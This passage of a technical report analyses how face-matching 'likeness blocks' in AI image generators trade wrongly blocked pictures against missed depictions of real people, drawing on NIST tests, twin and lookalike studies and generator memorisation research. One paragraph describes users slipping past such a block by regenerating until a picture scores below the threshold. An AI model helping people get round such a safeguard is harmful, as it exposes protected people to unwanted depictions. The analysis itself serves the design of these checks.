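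The thresholds for an FMR of 0.1% were correspondingly high, at 0.492 from FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 from Syn-Multi-PIE. On the controlled portraits in Color FERET, the FLUXSyn-ID threshold missed no mated pairs, but its actual FMR was 0.0007%, about 140 times lower than intended. On the more varied photographs in CFPW, the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold missed 28.5% of mated pairs, and the version set for an FMR of 0.001% missed 67.6%. In a likeness block, errors like these would mean few wrong blocks and many missed depictions.

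Thresholds did not transfer between the two synthetic collections either. The threshold set for a 0.1% FMR on FLUXSyn-ID gave 2.39% on Syn-Multi-PIE, nearly 24 times the target. The strictest Syn-Multi-PIE threshold missed 14.0% of mated pairs in FLUXSyn-ID. Apila concludes that synthetic faces are useful for preliminary calibration but that the final threshold needs checking on representative real photographs. He tested only one recognition model, and a larger one might behave differently.

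A likeness block compares invented faces with photographs of real people, a combination that Apila's impostor pairs do not include. *FaceKit* reports a closer test. It first measured how often 957 real photographs, held out of the generator's training, matched the training photographs. It then compared 4,746 generated faces with the same training photographs and found no more matches than the real ones had produced. A threshold set on real photographs therefore did not cause extra false matches on that generator's faces. The generator was built for images of rare-disease patients, so a company would have to repeat the test with its own model and gallery.

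### Depictions that score lower than photographs

The transfer problem can affect mated scores as well as impostor scores, because a generated picture of an actress often matches her reference photograph less closely than a second photograph would.

*AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) compared systems that receive a photograph of a person and draw that person in a new scene. On images of one person, two real photographs of the same individual had an average similarity of 0.521. The generated pictures averaged between 0.304 and 0.464 against a photograph that the systems had not received, with GPT-4o's image generator at 0.425. Scores against the photograph that the systems had received were higher, at 0.579 for GPT-4o and 0.734 for InstantID. Yuan attributes such gaps to copying, in which a model reproduces details of the particular photograph instead of the person's face in general. A likeness block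 would therefore find a depiction more easily if its gallery contained the photograph that the user uploaded. These averages don't give miss rates, but they suggest that a threshold tuned on pairs of real photographs will miss more depictions than expected.

Pictures of groups may be harder still. In *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025), a test of images containing several specified people, the identity score for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 fell from 31.8 with two people to 24.9 with five. Every other model tested also did worse as the number of people grew.

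Artistic style lowers scores for a different reason. *ArtFace* (2025), which adapts face recognition to historical portraits, explains that models trained on photographs struggle with paintings because paintings look so different from photographs and because portraits of the same sitter vary so much. For generated styles, *Training-Free Diffusion Framework for Stylized Image Generation with Identity Preservation* (2025) reports cosine similarities between photographs and their anime versions from 0.169 to 0.698, depending on the stylization method and the size of the face.

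Dai and colleagues measured the miss rates that such differences produce. They set ArcFace's thresholds on ordinary photographs, for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and kept them for the altered faces. ArcFace missed 24.5% of mated pairs in their main set of anime portraits and 47.8% when three other generators had made the portraits. It missed 43.3% when one image model had added makeup and 59.1% when a second model had. Their correction module helped less with the second model, cutting misses only to 48.5%, probably because they had not trained it on that model's output.

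Releasing a picture with a low match score does the protected person little damage if the likeness is so poor that nobody would recognise them. But Dai and colleagues describe their altered portraits as still recognisable to humans, and one of their results shows that much of the identity also survives in the embedding. When they compared each makeup portrait with a gallery of 152 people, the right person had the highest score 87% of the time, yet only 56.8% of mated pairs passed the threshold. Many portraits were therefore closest to the right person in the gallery, but not close enough to trigger a block.

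Hidden features cause misses too. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) tested AI tools that invent the part of a face under a mask, comparing the reconstructed faces of US senators with reference photographs. At an FMR of 1 in 100, 8.1% of the reconstructions failed to match, and at 1 in 1,000,000, 52.3% failed. A matcher might also miss a generated face partly covered by sunglasses or a scarf, though the experiment did not cover such pictures.

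The same researchers had ChatGPT reconstruct one senator's face 100 times, because a generative model produces a different picture on every attempt. A persistent user can therefore get past a likeness block by trying until one picture scores below the threshold. If each attempt had an independent 8.1% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 57% chance that at least one did. Real attempts aren't independent, because some faces are consistently easier to match than others, but the miss rate per image still understates a determined user's chance of success. Repeated blocks are evidence that a user is trying to depict a protected person, so under the expected-cost rule they raise *p* for that user's next image and justify a lower threshold. However, a user whose invented character keeps coming out like the actress would have the same record of blocks.

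## How does the number of protected people affect wrong blocks?

The calculation above compared each picture with a single reference face, but a working likeness block compares it with a whole gallery of them. An invented woman who looks nothing like the fair-haired actress might still match a newsreader or a senator.

### From one comparison to a gallery

Suppose the gallery holds one template for each of *N* people, none of whom appears in the picture. Each comparison has a chance of 1 − FMR of correctly finding no match, and the system releases the picture only if all *N* comparisons do so. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the others, we can multiply these chances together to get (1 − FMR)ᴺ. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that at least one comparison produces a match:

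FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and an approximation. When *N* × FMR is far below 1, FPIR is roughly *N* × FMR, so doubling the gallery about doubles the wrong blocks. The approximation slightly overestimates FPIR because it counts a picture twice if it matches two people. For example, when *N* × FMR is 0.2, the full formula gives an FPIR of about 0.18.

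The table applies the formula to two false match rates. The higher rate, 0.00003, is the overall FMR at the thresholds used in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results on one-to-one matching. The stricter rate, one in a million, is about what Apple claims for Face ID, according to *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests (Grother, 2026). The last column shows the FMR that would keep FPIR at 1%.

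| Protected people | FPIR at FMR 0.00003 | FPIR at FMR 0.000001 | FMR needed for 1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 25.9% | 1.0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 95.0% | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |

A phone normally compares a face with only its owner's, so at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a stranger has about a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. At the same FMR, a system that compares each picture with a gallery of 100,000 people would block almost one innocent picture in ten.

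NIST gives a smaller example, a casino with 500 known cheats in its gallery and an FMR of one in a million. This gives an FPIR of 1 in 2,000, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. Casino staff can check each alarm by taking more photographs, comparing the faces themselves or looking at the visitor's car and companions, but an automatic likeness block has no such check.

### The cost of holding FPIR steady

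As the last column shows, ten times as many protected people require an FMR ten times lower. The usual way to lower the FMR is to raise the threshold, which causes more missed depictions. If the company uses one threshold for the whole gallery, enrolling new people therefore weakens the protection of people already enrolled.

How much a stricter threshold weakens the block depends on the pictures. By the formula, keeping FPIR at 1% with ten people in the gallery requires an FMR of one in 1,000, and at that threshold ArcFace missed 24.5% of the makeup portraits. With a hundred people, the required FMR is one in 10,000, and ArcFace missed 43.3%. With 10,000 people, it is one in a million, and at that setting more than half of the reconstructed senators' faces failed to match.

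Software misses far fewer people when the photographs are good. NIST measures misses in a gallery search by the false negative identification rate (FNIR), the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the Japanese company NEC's software an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.1%. For an earlier round, ID Tech reported that the French company IDEMIA's software had FNIRs of 0.16% on police mugshots and 0.35% on visa and border photographs. Those searches used databases of 1.6 million images and an FPIR of 0.3%. If the formula holds for IDEMIA's software, its FMR was around 1 in 500 million.

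Accuracy has continued to improve. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one of a gallery of 12 million people. It also said that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it did not publish the error rates.

So a large gallery doesn't have to cause many errors of either kind if the pictures resemble mugshots and visa photographs, but generated pictures may not. Even among photographs, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that in at least 5% of images the right person ranked first, but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one. Today's software should do better, but a likeness block still can't rely on ranking, because every face, including an invented one, is closest to somebody in the gallery.

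### More photographs, faces and frames

The exponent in the formula is the number of comparisons. If the gallery holds *K* photographs of each person and the picture contains *M* faces, the exponent becomes *N* × *K* × *M*.

Companies have good reason to store several photographs of each person, since one may match a depiction that the others don't. Faces also change over time. Grother describes a test of Clearview AI's software in which searches with photographs taken ten years later missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys enrolled as young teenagers.

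With 10,000 protected people, five photographs each and an FMR of one in a million, the formula gives an FPIR of 4.9%, up from 1.0% with one photograph each. The real figure should lie between these, because a face that resembles one photograph of a protected person probably resembles the others too. There is little large-scale evidence on where it lies. NIST had suspended its tests with several photographs per person because they took too much computation, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021).

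Errors on different faces in one picture are closer to independent. At an FPIR of 1% per face, a picture of four invented people has a 3.9% chance of a wrong block, and a crowd of twenty has an 18% chance. The chance for the crowd could be higher, because faces in the background are small. Grother shows that very low-resolution images, including one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores between different people.

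A ten-second video at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false match, 91% of innocent videos would contain at least one. The true figure should be much lower because successive frames show nearly the same face and produce nearly the same embedding, but it won't fall to 1% if the face turns or blurs. Grother's results show that both false matches and false non-matches rise as the head turns away from the camera, and a rule that blocks a video on any single match would block an innocent video even if only one frame matched falsely.

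The same rule helps to catch real depictions, since the software needs to recognise the protected person only once. But faces in video are hard to recognise. Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows* describes an older NIST test in which even the more accurate algorithms identified people from about 60% to more than 99% of the time, depending largely on image quality.

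### Where the formula fails

Even with one photograph per person and one face per picture, the comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same generated face. If that face is blurred or turned away, its scores may be high against many people at once. False matches are then concentrated in a few pictures, so the share of pictures with at least one false match is lower than the formula predicts.

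For example, with a gallery of 10,000 people and an average FMR of 0.00003, the formula gives an FPIR of 25.9%. If nine pictures in ten instead have an FMR of 0.000001 and the rest have an FMR of 0.000291, the average is the same, but the FPIR is 10.4%. The system wrongly blocks 1% of the low-FMR pictures and 95% of the high-FMR ones. Fewer users would be wrongly blocked, but a user whose invented character had a high FMR would be blocked almost every time, and generating the same face again would rarely help.

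The FMR used to estimate wrong blocks should also reflect who is in the gallery. NIST measures it on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are more likely to be falsely matched than people chosen at random. A mixed gallery should therefore produce fewer wrong blocks than the table shows.

The formula doesn't apply to some software. NIST found that most one-to-many algorithms compare the new face with each template separately, but "a significant minority" do not. Some of these adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search, so the actress's score depends on who else is in the gallery. Others arrange the templates into an index, such as a graph that links similar faces, and search it without comparing the new face with every template.

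With some of these algorithms, FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. In a 2022 note, NIST gives an algorithm from the Chinese company SenseTime as an example that follows the formula and one from NEC as an example that doesn't. A constant FPIR may not remove the trade-off, so the company would still need to check whether a larger gallery made the software miss more depictions. NIST also points out that an index can make it harder to delete someone, which matters if protected people are free to withdraw.

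A company can't predict such software's behavior from one-to-one results, so it has to run searches against a gallery of the intended size, using pictures of people who aren't in the gallery. For a likeness block, those pictures should come from the image generator.

### Why half the blocks can be wrong at an FPIR of 1%

FPIR is the share of innocent pictures that the system wrongly blocks. To find what share of blocks are mistakes, we also need to know how many pictures depict protected people.

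Suppose a generator makes 1,000,000 pictures with one face each, and 1% of them depict a protected person. If the likeness block detects 95% of those 10,000 depictions, it correctly stops 9,500. At an FPIR of 1%, it also stops 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent pictures. The company could truthfully report that it wrongly blocks only 1% of innocent pictures, even though 51% of its blocks are wrong.

| Depictions among 1,000,000 pictures | FPIR | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
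|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 9,500 | about 94,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

With an FMR of one in a million, the first three rows correspond to galleries of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people. Detection stays at 95% in all three, so they show the effect of enrolling more people without changing the threshold. The last row shows that wrong blocks also outnumber correct ones when depictions are rare, even if the matcher is no worse.

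Whether 51% is too high depends on the harms, as in the earlier calculation. About one wrong block for each correct one might be acceptable for sexual images but hard to defend for ordinary portraits.

### A short list or open enrolment?

A company might protect a thousand public figures, or it might let any adult enrol. To keep the FPIR at 1%, it would need an FMR of about 1 in 100,000 for the thousand public figures, or about 1 in a billion if ten million adults enrolled. With ten million enrolled and an FMR of 1 in a million, a picture that shows none of them would still match ten on average, and the system would block almost every such picture.

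If a service makes a million innocent face pictures a day and has an FMR of one in a million, each person added to a small gallery causes about one more wrong block a day. Enrolling a film star is worthwhile if users try to depict the star a hundred times a day and the system catches 95 of those attempts. If someone tries to depict a private citizen once a year, enrolling her causes about 365 wrong blocks a year for at most one correct one. These request rates are invented, but the real rates for stars and private citizens surely differ greatly.

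Protecting private people can still be worth these wrong blocks, since a fake nude of a schoolteacher might do her more harm than hundreds of refused portraits do to the users who asked for them. But a company offering open enrolment should probably be more selective about which pictures it searches against the full gallery. Checking every harmless portrait against ten million faces would produce most of the wrong blocks and prevent little of the harm.

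Open enrolment also brings in more close relatives. Grother attributes high scores between supposedly different people in NIST's 12-million-person gallery to twins, siblings and people recorded under two identities. He says 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, so ten million American enrollees would include about 70,000 of them. If one twin enrolled and the other asked for a picture of herself, the system would probably refuse. A threshold high enough to tell them apart would probably miss many images that do depict enrolled people.

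Someone who enrolled twice could have a similar problem if the system let her use her likeness through one account but blocked it because of the other. YouTube can leave some of these cases for the enrolled person to review, but an image generator would have to resolve them before releasing the picture.

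## Why do invented faces match real people?

Twins cause wrong blocks because they look alike. An invented face can match a protected person for the same reason, since some people in a large gallery will resemble it by chance. The generator can also cause matches, either by reproducing a particular person's face learned from its training data or by repeatedly drawing much the same "generic" face, which matches anyone who looks like that.

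These causes have different consequences. Chance resemblance produces scattered wrong blocks, and more of them as the gallery grows. If the generator has reproduced a real person's face, the picture arguably depicts that person, so the block may be right even though the user never asked for a likeness. If the generator keeps drawing the same face, the wrong blocks repeatedly involve the same few protected people and affect users whose characters look like them.

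### Twins

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) describes NIST's test on twins, which used 5,938 images of 698 pairs. Researchers from West Virginia University photographed most of the pairs at Twins Days festivals, and images of the other 152 came from US travel and immigration records. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 1 in 10,000 comparisons between strangers of the same sex gave a false match.

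At those thresholds, five of the most accurate algorithms matched at least 99.5% of identical twin comparisons. They also matched 78% to 85% of comparisons between same-sex fraternal twins, who share only about half their genes, and 3% to 16% of comparisons between fraternal twins of different sexes. According to Grother, 2.4% of Americans are fraternal twins and 58% of fraternal pairs are of the same sex, so the same-sex fraternal result affects about 1.4% of the population, twice the share who are identical twins.

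Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms with fewer errors on mugshots did no better on twins. A few algorithms gave low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match two pictures of the same twin. NIST also considers it impractical to separate twins by raising the threshold. Scores between twins fell with age but usually stayed above the threshold. The festival comparisons used pictures taken on the same day, which may have made the twins look more alike than they would in a gallery search.

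*Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* reports that commercial software couldn't tell identical twins apart in experiments between 2011 and 2014. Its subtitle describes a neural network that surpasses humans at the task. Both results can be true because a network can give two pictures of the same twin a slightly higher similarity score than one picture of each twin, while both scores exceed an ordinary match threshold.

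NIST suggests that finer details, such as pores and skin texture, might separate twins, and notes that many networks shrink the image so much that these details disappear. Such details are unlikely to help a likeness block, because the generator makes up the pores in its pictures, so they can't show which twin a picture depicts.

### Unrelated lookalikes

In *Impact of Doppelgängers on Face Recognition*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues (2021) built a database of 400 pairs of unrelated lookalikes. They found the pictures by searching the web for terms such as "doppelgängers", and chose equal numbers of male and female pairs. Most of the faces belong to celebrities.

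In a follow-up, *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial recogniser on 389 of these pairs and on 3.66 million pairs of strangers. At a threshold that falsely matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers, the software matched 29.8% of the lookalike pairs. On Disguised Faces in the Wild, an older collection that includes impersonators, the figure was 17.1%.

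The table compares lookalikes with NIST's twins at the stricter setting of 1 in 10,000. The two studies used different recognisers and photographs, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Pair of people | Share of comparisons that matched |
|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.01%, by design |
| Impersonators and the people they resemble | 6.9% |
| Unrelated lookalikes | 17.2% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9% to 16.2% |
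| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3% to 84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

A stricter threshold removes a much smaller share of matches between lookalikes than between strangers. When Rathgeb and colleagues tightened the threshold from a false match rate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, matches between strangers fell a hundredfold, but matches between lookalikes fell only from 52.4% to 17.2%. A company that raises its threshold as its gallery grows will therefore remove most matches between dissimilar faces but keep many between lookalikes. The remaining wrong blocks are the hardest to call mistakes, because viewers might agree that the picture looks like the protected person.

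Even so, most pairs that people had labelled lookalikes did not match at that setting. On the recogniser's scale from 0 to 1, lookalikes averaged 0.34, compared with 0.05 for strangers and 0.92 for two pictures of the same person. Rathgeb and colleagues add that the software can also give high scores to faces that look quite different to people. A user may therefore be refused a picture because of a resemblance she can't see.

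### Why tests on strangers understate the problem

Testers usually form impostor pairs by matching up photographs at random. Such pairs are rarely lookalikes, so a threshold that works well on them may still mistake lookalikes for the same person. Rathgeb and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure makes face recognition look more secure than it is. They warn that an innocent person could match a lookalike on a blacklist, and a likeness block carries the same risk.

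If invented faces were a random sample of human faces, the ordinary FMR would still give the right average, because random pairs include lookalikes at their natural rate. The FMR is too low when lookalikes are more common than that. This could happen if a user describes an actress's hair, age and expression without wanting a picture of her, or if the generator tends to produce faces resembling famous people. Suppose 1 comparison in 1,000 involves faces as similar as the lookalikes in the database, and the rest involve strangers. At the strictest setting, the FMR would be 0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 17.2%, or about 0.027%, nearly three times the nominal rate.

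The embeddings contain some of the information needed to separate lookalikes from true matches. Rathgeb and colleagues used only the distance between ArcFace embeddings and found a threshold at which 3.7% of lookalikes passed as the same person and 3.7% of true matches failed. A classifier trained on blended faces lowered both errors to between 2.6% and 2.8%. But the true matches in this test were pairs of real photographs. Generated depictions of a person tend to match that person's photographs less closely, so a threshold strict enough to exclude lookalikes would miss a larger share of generated depictions than of real photographs.

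### An early test of copying

*This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, 2021) examines whether a face generator reproduces the people in its training data. The generator, StyleGAN2, turns random numbers into a face without a text prompt. NVIDIA had trained it on 70,000 photographs, each of a different person.

The researchers paired each of 57,094 training photographs with a generated face, paired the training photographs with one another, and scored all the pairs with five face matchers. They reasoned that if real people's identities had leaked into the generated faces, a real face and a generated one would be more alike on average than two real faces.

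Two of the matchers, ArcFace and SphereFace, showed this pattern. With two others, face_recognition and FaceNet, the generated faces were slightly farther from the real ones, and with the commercial MegaMatcher there was no significant difference. Accuracy doesn't explain these differences, because on a separate set of photographs MegaMatcher was the most accurate of the five, ArcFace came second, and SphereFace was far behind both. Tinsley and colleagues note that ArcFace and SphereFace were both designed around angles between embeddings, but they don't settle on a cause.

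At a threshold where ArcFace matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of real people, it matched real faces with generated ones 6.6 times as often. Tinsley and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk for the people in the training data.

Copying can't explain most of those matches, though. The threshold should have produced about 57 matches among the 57,094 pairs, but the actual rate was 6.6 times higher, or about 377 matches. Even if every generated face had been a perfect copy of someone in the training data, random pairing would have paired a copy with its original only about once. The generated faces were probably closer to real faces in general. The researchers made this more likely by using truncation, a common technique that improves image quality by keeping faces nearer to the generator's average. They also didn't compare the generated faces with people outside the training data, who might have matched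 just as often.

This result matters for a likeness block whether or not the generator copied anyone. A company that used ArcFace with this generator and set its threshold on pairs of real photographs would have had several times as many false matches as it expected, though not with some of the other matchers.

### Famous names and invented ones

Current image generators work from text, so a name in the prompt can produce a face. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied when that face is a real likeness and when the model makes it up. They collected the names and photographs of 1,269 people on English Wikipedia, ranging from world-famous to obscure, and altered each name slightly to make a fictitious one, such as "Jolie Fuster" from "Jodie Foster".

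They gave both sets of names to four openly available models: SDXL-Base, SDXL-Turbo, Flux1-Dev and Flux1-Schnell. Each model generated four pictures per name from the prompt "a picture of the person", followed by the name. The researchers used ArcFace to compare the pictures with each person's real photograph. In all four models, similarity to the photograph rose with the person's fame, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. Similarity also differed between models. For the actress Casey Wilson, the SDXL models' pictures had an average similarity to her photograph above 0.37, while the average for the Flux models stayed below 0.07.

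Alper and colleagues wanted to detect a memorised face without having a photograph of the person, so they looked for signs in the pictures themselves. The more useful sign for most purposes was dispersion, which measures how much the pictures for one name differ from one another. For *k* pictures with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₖ and average embedding *ē*,

*δ* = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*‖².

When a model has memorised a face, *δ* is small because the model draws that face each time; otherwise the pictures vary more. The other sign of memorisation was the distance between a name's average embedding and the nearest average for another name. Memorised faces tend to be distinctive, whereas unfamiliar names with similar demographic associations produce nearly the same average face.

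For SDXL-Base, the two signs together explained 58% of the variation in similarity to the real photograph. Given a real name and an altered one, the method would rank the real name as more likely to be memorised about 95% of the time in the more famous half of the list and 76% of the time in the less famous half. Guessing would give 50% in either half. For the other models, the signs explained between 33% and 44% of the variation in similarity.

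The similarity scores were less reliable for some groups. Alper and colleagues had people rate the likeness of SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities. The ratings agreed with ArcFace's scores much better for White celebrities (a correlation of 0.74) than for Black (0.44) or Asian (0.36) celebrities, and better for men than for women. A low score for a Black actress is therefore weaker evidence that the model failed to draw her than the same score for a White actor would be.

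NAMESAKES shows that some models can reproduce real people, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unasked, because every prompt contained a name. OpenAI's early trial of DALL·E 3 is more direct evidence of unrequested likenesses, because some prompts that named nobody produced public figures. The four models NAMESAKES tested are also older than the commercial generators now in use, and they differed so much that it is risky to extend the results to new models.

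### Why the *FaceKit* audit found no copying

The *FaceKit* test described earlier was better designed to detect copying because it used real patients held out of the generator's training as its benchmark. The generator was trained on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 other patients. For each generated or held-out face, the researchers kept only the closest training photograph for the same disease. They then set a threshold that 1% of the held-out photographs passed.

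Only 0.17% of the generated faces, or about 8 of 4,746, passed the threshold. With two other recognition models, the rates were 0.13% and 0.15%. At a looser threshold, which 20% of the held-out photographs passed, the rates for generated faces were between 12.7% and 16.0%. There was no clear excess of matches for diseases with few training patients either, although the results for the smallest groups were imprecise. The generated pictures did resemble the training photographs in texture and lighting when measured with a separate image-comparison tool, but that tool can barely tell one patient from another.

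These results conflict with the other two studies less than they first appear to. Tinsley and colleagues compared generated faces only with training faces, so they couldn't tell whether the generator had copied those faces or produced faces that were closer to everyone's. They also used truncation, which *FaceKit* did not. The *FaceKit* generator was trained on fewer than two photographs per patient on average, and it received a disease label instead of a name. A text-to-image model may have been trained on thousands of captioned photographs of a film star, so it has far more opportunity to learn her face, and a prompt can retrieve that face by name.

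The 0.17% also doesn't estimate how often a likeness block would stop an invented face, because the threshold behind it corresponds to an ArcFace similarity of 0.676, much stricter than the 0.2 to 0.3 that other researchers used for false match rates of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The looser threshold, which 20% of the held-out patients passed, still corresponds to 0.458. At 0.3, more than 12.7% of the generated faces and more than 20% of the held-out patients would probably have matched a training patient. Most of these patients are children, and a shared disease can give them similar features, so the figures would be lower for a mixed gallery of adults. The audit is good evidence that this generator didn't copy its training patients, but its faces could still match real people as often as other real faces do.

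### How varied are generated faces?

A generator can cause many wrong blocks without copying anyone if its faces are too much alike. The dispersion figures in NAMESAKES give a rough idea of how alike they are. Because each embedding has length 1, the average similarity between the *k* pictures for a name is

1 − *k* · *δ* / (*k* − 1).

For SDXL-Base, *δ* averaged 0.58 for altered names and 0.55 for random combinations of first names and surnames. With four pictures per name, these values give average similarities of about 0.23 and 0.27. Both exceed 0.216, Dai and colleagues' ArcFace threshold for an FMR of 1 in 1,000, so two pictures generated from the same unfamiliar name would often count as the same person, even though the model had no particular face to reproduce. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different versions of ArcFace.

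Pictures for one name usually share an apparent sex, age and ancestry, so these figures give some indication of variety within a demographic type. But real strangers of the same sex, age and ancestry also resemble one another more than random strangers do, and Alper and colleagues don't give a figure for them. Apila's synthetic collections also suggest low variety, since different invented people in them were more alike than different real people. Some generators may produce less variety than SDXL-Base, as Alper and colleagues cite research that found less variety in models compressed for speed or tuned for attractive pictures.

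Low variety in invented faces can concentrate wrong blocks without changing the overall rate. Suppose a gallery contains 1,000 people and 1% of all invented faces match someone in it. If the matches are spread evenly, each protected person accounts for 1 wrong block in every 100,000 pictures. Now suppose all the matches involve one actress, because she looks like the young woman the generator usually draws. If a tenth of all pictures show young women of that type, the system blocks 10% of those pictures and none of the others. Removing the actress from the gallery would end the wrong blocks but leave her unprotected.

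The same thing could happen in any demographic group whose faces the generator draws with little variety. Users who asked for people from that group would have more pictures blocked if a protected person looked like the generator's typical face for the group, and fewer if none did. This difference would remain even if the recogniser were equally accurate for every group, so NIST's tests on photographs can't detect it.

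The published breakdowns don't settle whether this happens. Alper and colleagues report how well their method detects memorised faces by race and sex, but not how varied the invented faces are. *FaceKit* measures variety, but breaks it down by disease. Its generated faces varied slightly less than real ones, with a median variance ratio of 0.94 across facial measurements. The ratio was lowest around the eyes, at 0.91, while the eyebrows and forehead varied slightly more than in the real photographs. A company could test its own generator by asking for many different people from each group, scoring how closely their faces match one another, and comparing the scores with those for real people from the same group.

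### The face that looked like Jennifer Lawrence

A post on Google's developer forum, *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, illustrates what a concentration of wrong blocks might look like. A user named Katje was using Google's AI to draw characters for stories. When Katje asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about one of the pictures, it replied that the woman shared some features with the actress Jennifer Lawrence but was not her. Lawrence's name also came up regularly for other pictures, including one of a woman with dark skin.

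Katje had been making reference sheets showing each character from four sides, then using them to place the character in new scenes. Some requests failed with vague errors such as "Other" or "Safety", which Katje blamed on the resemblance. Once, Katje gave the AI a photograph of a friend seen from behind and asked it to turn her around. The AI invented a face like Lawrence's and then, according to Katje, refused for a while to work with the picture.

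A reply on the forum explained that the training data may contain many pictures of celebrities, so a generic prompt such as "beautiful woman" often produces a face like a famous actor's, which triggers the deepfake filter. It advised describing characters with mixed ancestries, such as half-Estonian and half-Peruvian, and specific facial imperfections. This might work by making the face less like those the generator usually draws, but a user who wants an ordinary-looking character has to change the character to suit the filter.

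The report can't establish which cause applied, or even that a face match caused the refusals. The error messages didn't mention a likeness, and a chatbot may offer a name when asked whether a woman looks like someone famous, even if the resemblance is slight. The reply presents its explanation as fact without evidence from Google's logs.

In another post, *celebrity or their likenesses*, DoubleM had ChatGPT create a picture of a sports reporter, then used a Gemini image model to combine it with a picture of real people who were not celebrities. Google's video model Veo sometimes animated the result and sometimes refused, with a message that the image contained "celebrity or their likenesses". The post doesn't establish whether the filter reacted to the invented reporter or to one of the real people.

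Both users objected that Google was rejecting pictures made by its own software. Katje suggested that the system could recognise them by the watermark Google adds to generated images. But the watermark shows only that a picture is synthetic, and a deliberate deepfake of Lawrence made with the same generator would carry it too. To release one picture and block the other, the system would need evidence of how each face was produced, such as a record showing that the user had named nobody and uploaded no photograph of Lawrence. Even then, Google would have to decide whether to release an accidental likeness that viewers might mistake for her.

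## What has NIST measured about face-matching errors across demographic groups?

Wrong blocks can also affect some demographic groups more than others, because most face matchers are less accurate for some groups. The most detailed evidence comes from NIST, which tests matchers on government photographs of people whose sex, age and race or birthplace it knows.

### The 2019 study

In December 2019, Grother and colleagues published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, most of them companies. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers entering the country. The first three collections mostly meet standards for good portraits. The border pictures often don't, because they are taken quickly and in varying conditions.

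The mugshot records include each person's race. The other collections record only the country of birth, so Grother and colleagues used that as a rough substitute for race and kept to 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration. A result for West Africa therefore describes people born there and applies to Black Americans only by inference.

Much of the earlier debate about bias concerned software that guesses a person's sex from a single photograph. Journalists often cited two studies of this software. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, says in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, its reply to the NIST study, that the most quoted result was an error rate of nearly 35% for Black women. Guessing someone's sex doesn't involve comparing two faces, so that figure can't be used as an error rate for face matching.

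Grother and colleagues applied one threshold to all groups, as almost every working system does. They criticise academic studies that compare groups' misses at equal false match rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. That method hides differences in false matches and misstates how often a system with a single threshold would miss a match.

### False matches in 2019

False match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

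On the application photographs, most algorithms had their highest false match rates (FMRs) for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Rates were slightly lower for people born in South Asia and Central America, and usually lowest for those born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged adults, and the youngest and oldest had the most.

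On the mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. The order depended on sex and the algorithm. An annex, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), lists about 3 million impostor pairs for each combination of sex and race it tabulates. At a false match rate of 0.00003, the usual setting in these tests, 3 million pairs produce about 90 false matches, enough to detect a tenfold difference easily.

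Some algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, with low false match rates that were sometimes lower than those for white faces. In NIST's announcement of the study, Grother called this "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce fairer results. The study did not test whether training data explained the difference.

Error rates can differ by a large ratio between groups even when all the rates are small. The Security Industry Association cites one algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men on mugshots. These were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, which implies a rate of about 0.01% for white men. In 10,000 comparisons with other people of the same race and sex, a Black woman would get an average of 10 false matches and a white man about one.

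### Misses in 2019

False non-match rates ranged from below 0.5% for the best algorithms to above 10% for the worst, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the demographic group. On high-quality application photographs, false non-matches were so rare that Grother and colleagues had trouble measuring differences between groups.

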